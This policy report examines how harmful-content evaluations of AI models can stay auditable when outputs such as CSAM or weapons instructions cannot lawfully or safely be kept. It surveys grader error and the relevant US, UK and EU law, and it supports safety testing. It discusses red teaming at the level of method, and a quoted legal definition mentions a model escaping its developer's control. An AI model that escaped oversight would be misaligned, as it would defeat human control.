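# Keeping AI Safety Tests Auditable Without Storing the Harmful Content They Produce

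## Why deleting the outputs makes a safety test hard to check

A harmful-content evaluation tests how often, or how well, an AI model produces dangerous or illegal output when someone tries to elicit it. Examples of such output are instructions for making a weapon, working malware and sexual images of children. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and academic groups run them too. Much of this work is red teaming, which means testing a model by acting as a hostile user would.

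The result of a safety test is usually a number, and people who had no part in the test rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among them. The best way to check the number is with a copy of everything the model returned. But some of that material is illegal to hold and the rest is risky, so testers have good reasons to delete it. Deletion makes the test less auditable, meaning that outsiders are less able to check that the reported result follows from what the testers did. Some checks become impossible, while others are hardly affected.

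### From prompt to violation rate

The tester writes or collects a set of prompts and sends each one to the model. The model returns an output, which may be text, an image, audio, video or code. A grader, who may be a person or a program, labels each output as prohibited or not. The violation rate is the share of prompts that led to an output graded as prohibited. The run record is everything the tester keeps other than the outputs, namely the model version, prompts, settings, labels and times.

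*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) measured how much hazardous biomedical detail five deployed models would disclose. It phrased each of 24 scenarios in 20 ways, which gave 480 prompts and, across the five models, 2,400 outputs. A rule-based program graded each output on a four-step scale from refusal to a complete procedure. With the upper two steps counted as failures, the models' failure rates ranged from 9.2% to 64.0%. One model's rate depends on how blocked requests are counted, because the provider's own filter blocked 93 of the 480 requests before any answer came back. Zhu and colleagues counted these as refusals and got 21.5%; excluding them gives 26.6%. They publish both figures, since a reader who saw only one would not know whether it included the blocked requests.

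In an invented example that later sections also use, a laboratory sends 10,000 prompts to a model and gets one output for each. An automatic grader flags 200 of the outputs as prohibited, so the laboratory reports a violation rate of 2%. Suppose for now that it then deletes all the outputs and keeps only the run record.

### What an outsider would want to check

Did the laboratory run the test at all, and on the model it names? Are the labels right? Did it leave anything out?

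The run record alone is weak evidence that the test was run as reported. Anyone can make up a file of 10,000 labels with 200 marked "prohibited". Ten thousand plausible outputs are harder to fake, but another model could write them, so even a full archive would not be proof by itself.

Another problem is knowing which model was tested, because a company can test one version and release another, or test the same version behind an extra filter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state the exact version and the safeguards active during the test. It cites reports that give results only with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Storing the outputs helps little here, since it is seldom possible to tell from a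 text which version of a model wrote it.

Omissions are harder still to see from outside. If the laboratory in the example dropped 100 of the flagged prompts without saying so, its rate would fall to about 1%. It could also run the test three times and report only the lowest figure, and a perfect archive of the reported run would not reveal the other two. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The remedy starts with a full count of attempts. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a briefing from the industry body Technology Coalition, compares 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts with 500 in 10 million, which are rates of 50% and 0.005%.

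That leaves the labels, and here an outsider can do very little without the outputs.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Strictly, a test is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get the same outputs or, more loosely, the same violation rate. People often use the word without saying which result they expect to match. Re-grading the original outputs and proving that nobody has edited the record are separate checks.

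| Aim | What the outsider must have | Original outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the exact outputs | The same model, prompts, settings and random choices | Yes, or fingerprints of them, to compare against |
| Repeat the rate | The model, prompts, settings and grader | No |
| Re-grade the same outputs | The outputs and the grading rules | Yes |
| Prove that nobody altered the record | A fingerprint of the record from the time of the test | No for labels and logs; yes to tie a fingerprint to a particular output |

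It is rarely practical for an outsider to repeat a test exactly. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different text each time. Zhu and colleagues warn that updates, hidden instructions and new moderation rules can also change how a commercial model behaves while its name stays the same. A successful repetition would also leave the outsider holding the prohibited material.

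Repeating the rate is more realistic, if the comparison allows for chance. Suppose the model in the example has a true rate of 2% on these prompts and each output is independent. The standard deviation of the number of flags is then at most √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14, so a second run would usually produce between 172 and 228 flags, a rate of 1.7% to 2.3%. The rate can vary more in smaller tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes running one safety benchmark five times on the same model, with enough variation that a researcher's interpretation of the result might depend on luck. Even when two rates match, both can be wrong, because a second run that uses the same grader repeats the grader's mistakes.

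Those mistakes can be large. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automatic graders on 596 outputs that people had already labelled. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful outputs, with some false alarms. Three general-purpose chat models, prompted as graders, caught between 6% and 65%. If 300 of the 10,000 outputs in the example were truly prohibited, the weakest of the three chat models would catch 18 of them and the best would catch 195. Leaving false alarms aside, the laboratory would report a violation rate of 0.2% or 2% for the same model, depending on the grader.

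Graders also err in the other direction, by flagging harmless outputs as harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people re-read 6,642 outputs that an automatic grader had flagged. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 of them harmful, but the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped, so the exact split is uncertain. Four other automatic graders then did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these outputs. They would do better on all the outputs of an ordinary run, because these outputs came from deliberate attacks and the first grader had already removed the easy refusals. But a violation rate counts only flagged outputs, and the paper's results cast doubt on those flags.

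Researchers could find these errors only because somebody had kept the outputs. In the invented example, the false alarms are among the 200 flagged outputs and the missed cases are among the other 9,800. If the laboratory kept only the flagged outputs, an outsider could find the false alarms and lower the 2% figure, but couldn't find the missed cases that would raise it.

Proving that nobody altered the record is the easiest of the four aims. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if one bit of the file changes. Years later, an auditor can use it to check that the label file is the one the laboratory had on the day of the test, but not that the labels were right.

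### What testers publish now

Independent checking was already difficult before storing the outputs became a concern. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that no leading company then offered reproducible evaluations of how well its safeguards worked. It also described outside researchers who, unsure of what they could share, showed their findings only to close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce.

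Recent advice on evaluation mostly favours keeping more data. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a bare pass or fail is not credible evidence, and that the log should include the grader's input, rubric and decision. When they re-read the logs of a 50-task customer-service test, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average score across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. In a harmful-content evaluation, though, the grader's input is the harmful output. Kirgis and colleagues propose redaction and gated access for sensitive logs. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, evaluators should likewise either provide their outputs or explain how others can get access to them.

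*Enmo Safety* (2026), which describes a system for overseeing language models from outside, publishes only aggregates and keeps the raw outputs on the machine that ran the test. Its code is public, so a reader can rebuild the tables and run the test again, but cannot see the outputs behind the original figures. The policy of Zhu and colleagues allows labels to be released separately from the text, withholds the complete procedures from open release, and leaves room for controlled access. An outsider who has only the labels can redo all of the statistics but cannot check the labels against the text. Two people independently labelled 250 of the outputs without seeing the labelling program's verdicts, and the program matched their agreed labels 91.2% of the time. That is a respectable check, but an outsider who cannot see the 250 outputs has to take it on trust.

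### What storage risks

The reasons against keeping an output depend on what it contains. For storage, outputs fall into three classes, and a single run can produce all three.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated images where the law covers them, is illegal to possess in most countries, so storing a test's outputs can be a crime whatever the tester intended. OpenAI notes that red teaming a model with CSAM is illegal in the United States even when the material is simulated. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, reports that as a result no standard evaluation datasets exist, so testers lack the usual means of comparing one grader with another. The Technology Coalition warns that a test can also produce illegal content that nobody was seeking.

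Weapons instructions and malware are lawful to hold in many places but hazardous. An archive of them saves a thief the work of sorting, because the grader has already done it. Out of 10,000 outputs, mostly refusals and harmless text, it has picked the 200 worth stealing. A severity scale narrows the search further. The rates that Zhu and colleagues report imply that roughly 57 of their 2,400 outputs reached the top level. It is uncertain how dangerous such an archive is, because their scale measures how complete a procedure looks and does not test whether it would work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details of this kind out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party and printing that party's statement. This reduces the number of copies in circulation, but the third party must then keep its copy secure.

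The remaining class is sensitive material: intimate images of adults, personal data, and hate speech. Laws on holding it vary, and much of the danger is that it could be exposed. A model can return a real person's address or put a real person's face on a naked body, and a copy kept in a test archive can leak.

Leaks of AI data are common enough to plan for. In March 2025 a security researcher found an unsecured database belonging to GenNomis, a South Korean image-generation service, with more than 90,000 AI-generated explicit images, some depicting minors, according to OECD's *Exposed AI Deepfake Database Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2025). Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes an open storage bucket at 302.ai that held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information, though investigators confirmed no malicious access.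 Handing data to a contractor does not remove the risk. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) reports a breach at a supplier of training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, after attackers planted malicious code in a software library used by thousands of companies. An extortion gang claimed to have taken up to four terabytes. None of these was an archive of safety-test outputs, so they are weak evidence of how often such archives leak, but they show that both careless storage and a compromised supplier can expose AI data in bulk.

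Some of the harm occurs even if nothing leaks. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) rejects the idea that synthetic images have no victims, since offenders have used AI to make new material of known survivors and of children who had not been abused before. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a statement from the UK's AI Security Institute, also counts the children whose likenesses appear in such images among those harmed. Viewing the material can also harm people. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks of exposure for red teamers, content moderators and police. Re-grading increases this exposure. If two auditors each read the 200 flagged outputs in the example, the check adds 400 viewings of material that the laboratory had reason to show to nobody.

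## Check which outputs may lawfully be made and held

When a tester gets an image model to produce CSAM, making the image and keeping it may be separate offences. Deleting the file ends the possession, but the tester may still be liable for having made it. Most exceptions in current law cover only one of these acts, so a laboratory has to check whether each is lawful, for each class of output and in every country where it works.

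### Two American statutes

US federal law covers AI-generated sexual images of children through two statutes, which rest on different limits to the First Amendment's protection of speech. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains both limits. Obscene material has no protection, whether it depicts adults or children, real or not. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Sexual images of real children have no protection even when they are not obscene, because producing and circulating them harms those children.

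An AI-generated image may fall outside both categories. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show a minor. It held that the First Amendment protects such an image if it is not obscene and nobody used a real child to make it. Congress responded in 2003 by rewriting one statute and adding another.

The rewritten statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2252A, punishes anyone who knowingly receives, distributes or possesses "child pornography" (the older term the statute still uses) or knowingly accesses it with intent to view it. Possession carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the image involves a prepubescent child or one under 12. Receiving or distributing carries between five and 20 years. The definition covers images of real minors, images altered so that an identifiable child appears in them, and computer-generated images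 that an ordinary viewer would think showed a real minor. Pfefferkorn reported in 2024 that no court had yet decided whether the last category is constitutional after the 2002 ruling.

A defendant can defend against a possession charge under section 2252A by showing that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. This defence does not apply to altered images of identifiable children, and it may be hard to prove for a generated image. In Pfefferkorn's view, Congress can ban a generated image if the model's training data included real abuse imagery. Testers seldom know everything another company's model was trained on. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that many generated abuse images come from open-source models trained on real abuse imagery. Someone testing one of those models could not safely rely on the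 defence, even if the child in the output does not exist.

Congress added section 1466A, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, to the U.S. Code. It covers drawings and cartoons, and the minor depicted need not exist. Knowingly producing, distributing or receiving such a depiction is punishable by five to 20 years in prison, and possessing one is a separate offense. In most cases prosecutors must prove that the image is obscene, which takes more work than a case under section 2252A. That may be why they have rarely used section 1466A. When Pfefferkorn searched a legal database in December 2023, she found 7,475 cases citing section 2252A and 138 citing section 1466A.

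Section 1466A has no exception for research. The *Miller* test considers whether the work itself has scientific value, and a good reason for making an image does not obviously give the image any. The section also punishes attempts, so sending a prompt may be an offense even if the model refuses it. Its definition of a visual depiction includes stored data that can be converted into an image, so keeping an output in a form that nobody can view directly does not take it outside the section.

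OpenAI's statement that red teaming with simulated CSAM is illegal is slightly too broad as a description of the law, because a generated image may be protected speech if it is not obscene, shows no identifiable child and is not derived in any way from real abuse imagery. The statement is still a sound working rule, since no laboratory can be sure in advance that its outputs will meet all of those conditions.

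Both statutes apply to images but not text, although general obscenity law can apply to sexual writing about children. Other laws cover sexual images of real adults. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but not merely to hold them. State laws on such images vary.

### The defence for fewer than three images

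Both federal statutes contain a narrow defence for a defendant who possessed fewer than three images and who, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy each one or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave it access. The defendant must not have kept any image or let anyone else see one.

This suits the accidental illegal output that the Technology Coalition warns of, but it is little use in a planned evaluation. At the 2% violation rate in the invented example, a tester would expect an image model to produce its third prohibited image after about 150 of the 10,000 prompts. A tester who destroyed each image before the next one appeared might never possess three, but the wording is unclear about how to count in that case.

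Even a favourable answer would leave the tester exposed, because the defence applies only to possession. It does not answer a charge of receiving an image under either statute, or of producing one under section 1466A. It also conflicts directly with auditing. A tester who shows the image to a second grader, or holds it for an outside auditor, loses the defence. The only outsider who may see the image is a law enforcement agency. (Online services that report CSAM have a separate duty to preserve what they reported for a year.)

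### What the Anderegg ruling changes

In August 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit limited section 1466A, but the limit helps private individuals more than laboratories. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image model Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to generate hundreds of sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to someone under 16. The trial court dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court upheld that decision in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Judge Lee, 2026).

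The case depended on which of two precedents applied. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish possession at home when the images show real children, because the aim was to protect the victims rather than to control what people think. The government conceded that Anderegg's images depicted no actual child.

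Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints the opinion, which addresses two government arguments against applying *Stanley*. The government argued that Anderegg's computer and software had moved through interstate commerce, and that *Stanley* protected only obscene material involving adults. The court replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that *Stanley* depended on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

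The government then argued that generated images endanger real children much as photographs do. It said that offenders could use them for grooming and that they might make abuse seem normal. It also said that allowing them would sustain the market for real material and make it harder to prosecute people who hold it. The Supreme Court had rejected these arguments in 2002. It had left room for stronger evidence of a link between virtual images and abuse, but the appeals judges found that the government had only repeated its earlier arguments. The judges said they had misgivings about applying the 2002 decision to present technology, but they followed it because it was binding.

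The ruling's limits matter more to a tester than its result. It concerns possession in a private home, not on a company's servers. The production and distribution charges against Anderegg remain, so even a researcher working at home could be prosecuted for making the images. The court also repeated that the right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to receive it from someone else. That could matter to anyone who tests a model over the internet, because the images come from another company's machines. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

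*Anderegg* may not last, so a laboratory that based its storage policy on the decision would be taking a risk. Lee, who wrote it, and one of the other two judges added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance because generated images are now virtually indistinguishable from photographs. Calvert (2026) made the same request in November in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*.

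### Proposals for an American safe harbor

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a defined activity, here good-faith testing, from liability. Mithani reported in September 2025 that no federal safe harbor covered companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce CSAM. There was evidently still none in April 2026, when OpenAI asked the federal government for one in *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026).

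Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, but that exception gives no protection against federal charges. Likewise, a federal safe harbor would leave testers exposed to state prosecutors unless it overrode state laws. OpenAI cites a count by the group Enough Abuse that found 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025.

Legal risk already discourages some safety testing. Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools for detecting child abuse material, recommends red teaming as one of the most important precautions a developer can take, and companies including Meta and Microsoft have committed to principles that call for it. But a Thorn engineer told Mithani that Thorn doesn't do more red teaming because nobody is sure which parts are legally risky. When a Thorn model performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners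 who are allowed to store and review the material.

Pfefferkorn, now a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that the most effective remedy would be a short, narrow act of Congress. The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a "comfort letter", a public assurance that it will not prosecute this kind of testing. The department set a precedent in 2022, when it adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer crime statute. An executive order is another possibility, but a later administration can withdraw an order or a letter at any time. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would not cover most testers.

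A comfort letter from prosecutors also would not stop private lawsuits; only legislation could do that. Under section 2252A, anyone aggrieved by an offence under either federal statute can sue for damages, including punitive damages. That could include a real person whose likeness appeared in an output.

OpenAI asks states to protect good-faith work to detect and report exploitation, preserve evidence for investigations, and carry out safety research and red teaming. It asks federal policymakers for clear protection for image-based red teaming, in cooperation with the Justice Department. It had earlier backed a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act. None of the proposals in its 2026 document mentions keeping outputs so that an outsider can check a test result, so a law based on them could legalize the tests but leave storing their outputs illegal.

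The main worry about any safe harbor is that offenders would pose as safety testers. To address this, Pfefferkorn would protect only people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. This would make impersonation harder, but the company would decide who may test its model. Longpre and colleagues sought a safe harbor largely for independent researchers, whom Pfefferkorn's version would not protect unless the company agreed to take them on. Licences from a public authority would avoid that problem but would require more administration.

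Others object that a safe harbor would excuse careless companies. Pfefferkorn has encountered this objection in Congress, where some feel that large technology firms deserve punishment rather than help. OpenAI's proposal partly answers it by excluding negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct, so a company that left its test outputs on an open server would lose protection. But the exclusion works only if someone can later establish how the company behaved, and good faith is hard to demonstrate without records. A safe harbor with this exclusion ought therefore to require a run record even where it forbids keeping the images.

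OpenAI also asks states to make clear that deliberately prompting a model for CSAM is a criminal attempt even if the model blocks the request. That would help police act against offenders who probe a model's safeguards. But red-teamers send the same kind of prompt thousands of times in a test run, so a state that adopted the attempt rule without the safe harbor would make testing legally riskier than it is now.

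### The United Kingdom's testing defence

British law is clearer about fictional children. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is illegal even when AI generated them. Photorealistic outputs usually count as "pseudo-photographs" under a 1978 act, and a 2009 act covers other prohibited images of children. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing a pseudo-photograph but not to making one, which is what a tester does. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge of the bill, therefore wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were legally blocked from testing, or at significant legal risk if they tried.

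Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself. A laboratory also needs regulations that are in force and an authorisation under them. The Act contains no rules on storage or deletion, so any such rules would have to come from the regulations or the authorisation.

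**Who may be authorised.** The Act does not restrict authorisation to any particular type of body. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* refers to organisations with a legitimate need to test, and adds that the minister may authorise officials in the Home Office or another department. Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, but does not approve individual authorisations. Because only authorised persons have the defence, an outside auditor would probably also need authorisation to look at the outputs.

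The defence can cover activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing a technology. The purpose of the test must be to investigate either whether someone made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, or whether anyone could use it for that. Measuring a violation rate fits the second purpose, but keeping the outputs to train a filter fits less clearly.

Regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation or leave the minister to set them case by case. They may also let the minister vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to recover costs, and enforce the conditions, if necessary through new criminal offences punishable with a fine. The reason given in the memorandum is the risk that an authorised tester might substantially fail to comply with safety conditions. In the Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing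 Bill Debate*, Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards".

Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply. For England and Wales, they include making, showing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, sharing intimate images, and creating fake intimate images of adults. They also include possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children. That offence matters for tests of language models because it applies to text. Hanson's letter mentions advice on grooming techniques as something testers should be able to look for. There are parallel lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

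Another listed offence, which is new, covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce CSAM. It carries a maximum sentence of five years, but had not yet come into force when the testing power did. Without a defence, an investigator who obtained such a model to study it could commit a crime before generating any images.

The list in section 112 omits the offence in section 107 of the same Act of possessing or publishing pornographic images of sexual activity with a child under 16, which was also not yet in force at that point. The minister can easily fix this by adding the offence by regulation. Until then, a tester cannot assume that an authorisation covers every sexual output a model might return.

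### Does the British defence cover keeping the outputs?

An earlier version of the bill expressly covered storage. Clause 63(5) to (8) would have let the minister authorise tests for child sexual abuse image generators and things done in connection with those tests, "including the retention of information", according to the government's memorandum. In November 2025 the government replaced that clause with what became sections 111 and 112, dropping the reference to retention.

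The evidence suggests that the defence covers the archive as well as the test itself, although the omission could mean that it covers only the test. The memorandum describes the new power as an expansion of the old one and gives no sign that anything was meant to be removed. The phrase "in connection with" is broad enough to include storage. Several of the listed offences are possession offences, and a defence to possession would be of little use if testers could not hold the material for any length of time. The list also includes showing indecent images to others, which testers would need to do if a second person were to re-grade them.

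So the power is probably wide enough for regulations to allow retention, but nothing obliges the minister to allow it. One authorisation might require deletion within hours, while another might allow a small sealed sample to be kept for an auditor. Retention is the most important detail of the British scheme for auditability, and Parliament has left it to regulations and to conditions that the minister can set without a vote.

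Some British defences depend on deleting material quickly, but they fit testing even less well than the American one. A person charged with possessing an illegal image generator has a defence if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A tester could hardly make a similar claim about a model's outputs, because the model produced them in response to the tester's own prompts.

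### The European Union

A 2011 European Union directive requires each member state's criminal law, at a minimum, to punish producing and possessing child pornography, which it defines to include realistic images of children who do not exist. States may exempt such images if a person makes and holds them solely for private use, no real material was used to make them, and there is no risk of their spreading. A laboratory that plans to show its outputs to an auditor would struggle to meet those conditions.

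The directive contains no specific defence for testing, but it applies only to acts committed "without right". According to its preamble, member states may rely on that wording to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. Whether a laboratory can test lawfully therefore depends on the country, and authorisation in one member state would not automatically protect an auditor in another. In 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement directive that would cover AI-generated material more explicitly.

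### Weapons, explosives and secrets

For outputs with no sexual content, legality usually depends on what a person intends to do with the information or who receives it. Making and keeping such an output is therefore often lawful even when sharing it is not.

The United Kingdom is stricter than the United States here. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Viewing such information online is also an offence. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Working bomb-making instructions would plainly qualify, and the prosecution need not show that the holder had a terrorist purpose. A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the statute lists journalism and academic research as examples. It does not list safety testing by a company, but the examples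 are not exhaustive and such testing looks like a reasonable candidate for the defence.

Section 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists no offences concerning terrorism, explosives, export controls or official secrets. A laboratory authorised to test for CSAM would still have to rely on a reasonable excuse if the same run produced instructions for a bomb. The minister can amend the list but might not easily be able to add these offences, because the heading of section 111 confines the defence to "obscenity etc offences".

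A U.S. federal statute makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. A tester who generates, grades and stores such instructions has no such intention, and giving them to a trusted auditor does not break this rule either. American criminal law thus leaves the tester to decide how to secure an archive of them.

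An ordinary audit can break export control law. US rules restrict the transfer of certain technical information to other countries, and they treat showing it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Information that is already public is generally exempt, so the rules are not a problem when a model repeats a textbook, but they might be when it works out an unpublished production method for a controlled item. The laboratory could keep that output but still need a licence before a foreign auditor or employee could read it.

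The law is most restrictive for nuclear weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classes all data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on the data's source, and the government has argued that it covers work by private citizens who had no access to secrets. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had written without using classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the courts never finally settled the point. On the government's reading, a model could produce Restricted Data that no human had written down. The criminal penalties for disclosing it depend on an intent to harm the United States or reason to believe that harm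 will follow, but a laboratory without a government partner would be unwise to risk a court case.

Malware is legally easier to keep. The main US computer crime statute punishes people who use malicious code to cause damage, and British law punishes people who make, obtain or supply it for use in an offence. A tester who keeps a copy on an isolated machine normally does neither.

### Which outputs may be made and kept

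A laboratory cannot apply a single storage rule to all 10,000 outputs of a run, so it has to sort them by content first. For CSAM, it must establish what the law permits before it sends any prompt.

| Output | Country | May a tester generate it? | May it be kept, and by whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated CSAM images | United States | No, unless the image is neither obscene nor connected with any real child, which is hard to know in advance | Not by testers. Someone with fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy or report them. *Anderegg* protects obscene images of fictional children only in a private home |
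| AI-generated CSAM images | United Kingdom | Only with an authorisation under section 111 regulations | By authorised persons, if their conditions allow it |
| Realistic AI-generated CSAM images | European Union | Generally no; national law may provide a scientific defence | By whoever national law exempts |
| Extreme pornography, fake intimate images, written guidance on child abuse | United Kingdom | Only safely with an authorisation that covers the offence | By authorised persons, if their conditions allow it |
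| Intimate images of adults | United States | Often, but state law varies | Often by the tester; publishing without consent is a federal crime |
| Instructions for explosives and other weapons | United States | Yes, without criminal intent | By the tester; export rules may limit who else can see them |
| Instructions useful to terrorists | United Kingdom | Only with a reasonable excuse | By someone with a reasonable excuse, such as an academic researcher |
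| Nuclear weapons design | United States | Legally uncertain without government involvement | Safely only by people whom the government has cleared |
| Malware | United States and United Kingdom | Yes, without intent to misuse it | By the tester, on the same condition |

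## Check which records must be kept, and for how long

Once a laboratory knows which outputs it may keep, it still has to check whether it must keep any of them. None of the main American and European laws on advanced AI requires a developer to store every test output, but they do require it to keep certain documents about its tests for years. A court or regulator can also forbid it to delete evidence relevant to a case.

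### What three American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three apply to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and place the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

The laws deal only with catastrophic risks. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reprints the California definition, which requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's control. Tests for weapons instructions can fall within this definition, but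 tests for CSAM, intimate images or hate speech do not, so these laws don't require anyone to keep records of them.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If it does, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

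That rule covers only what a developer wrote into a document and then removed, so a developer can reduce what it has to keep by writing less. If the laboratory in the invented example quotes one of its 200 flagged outputs in a report and blacks it out, it must keep the quotation for five years. If it reports only the 2% figure, it has nothing to redact, and the rule does not stop it from deleting every output that day.

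All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep more records than the redaction rule requires. If a state attorney general challenged a published violation rate, the label file and grading rules would help show that the developer had reported its results honestly, though not that the labels were right.

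### The replication duty that New York dropped

The earlier version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. That version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to record their specific tests and test results "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep the record for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

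The governor signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the earlier text. Its transparency section, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Transparency requirements* (2026), closely follows California's law. It keeps the five-year rule for redacted information but does not require tests to be recorded in enough detail to replicate them.

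The dropped duty would not have required anyone to store outputs, since a run record is enough to repeat a testing procedure. It was still the closest any of the three states came to requiring a run record, and none of them now expressly requires a developer to keep its prompts.

Josephine Schwab, a researcher at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, criticises the amended law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but a cursory evaluator satisfies the law as well as a rigorous one. Schwab wants New York to require checks including "capability replication", in which an independent body verifies that a developer's own evaluations are accurate and not cherry-picked. That body would need much of the information that the original bill required developers to save. Schwab notes that the state office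 overseeing RAISE can make rules. Such rules might restore part of the duty to save this information.

### What an Illinois auditor may see

Illinois is the only one of the three states that makes frontier developers hire an auditor. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

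The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit must assess compliance with the whole section of the law that requires it, including the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor who doubted a published violation rate could reasonably argue for access to the test outputs behind it. But this right of access does not require the developer to have kept those outputs.

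The Act allows the developer to require that the auditor read materials on the developer's premises, and to restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These restrictions suit hazardous outputs, since an auditor can inspect weapons instructions without creating a second archive of them, but the auditor may leave without evidence to support the verdict. The audit report must describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed, and the developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. If the developer deletes the outputs after the audit, later readers will be unable to check the auditor's description against them.

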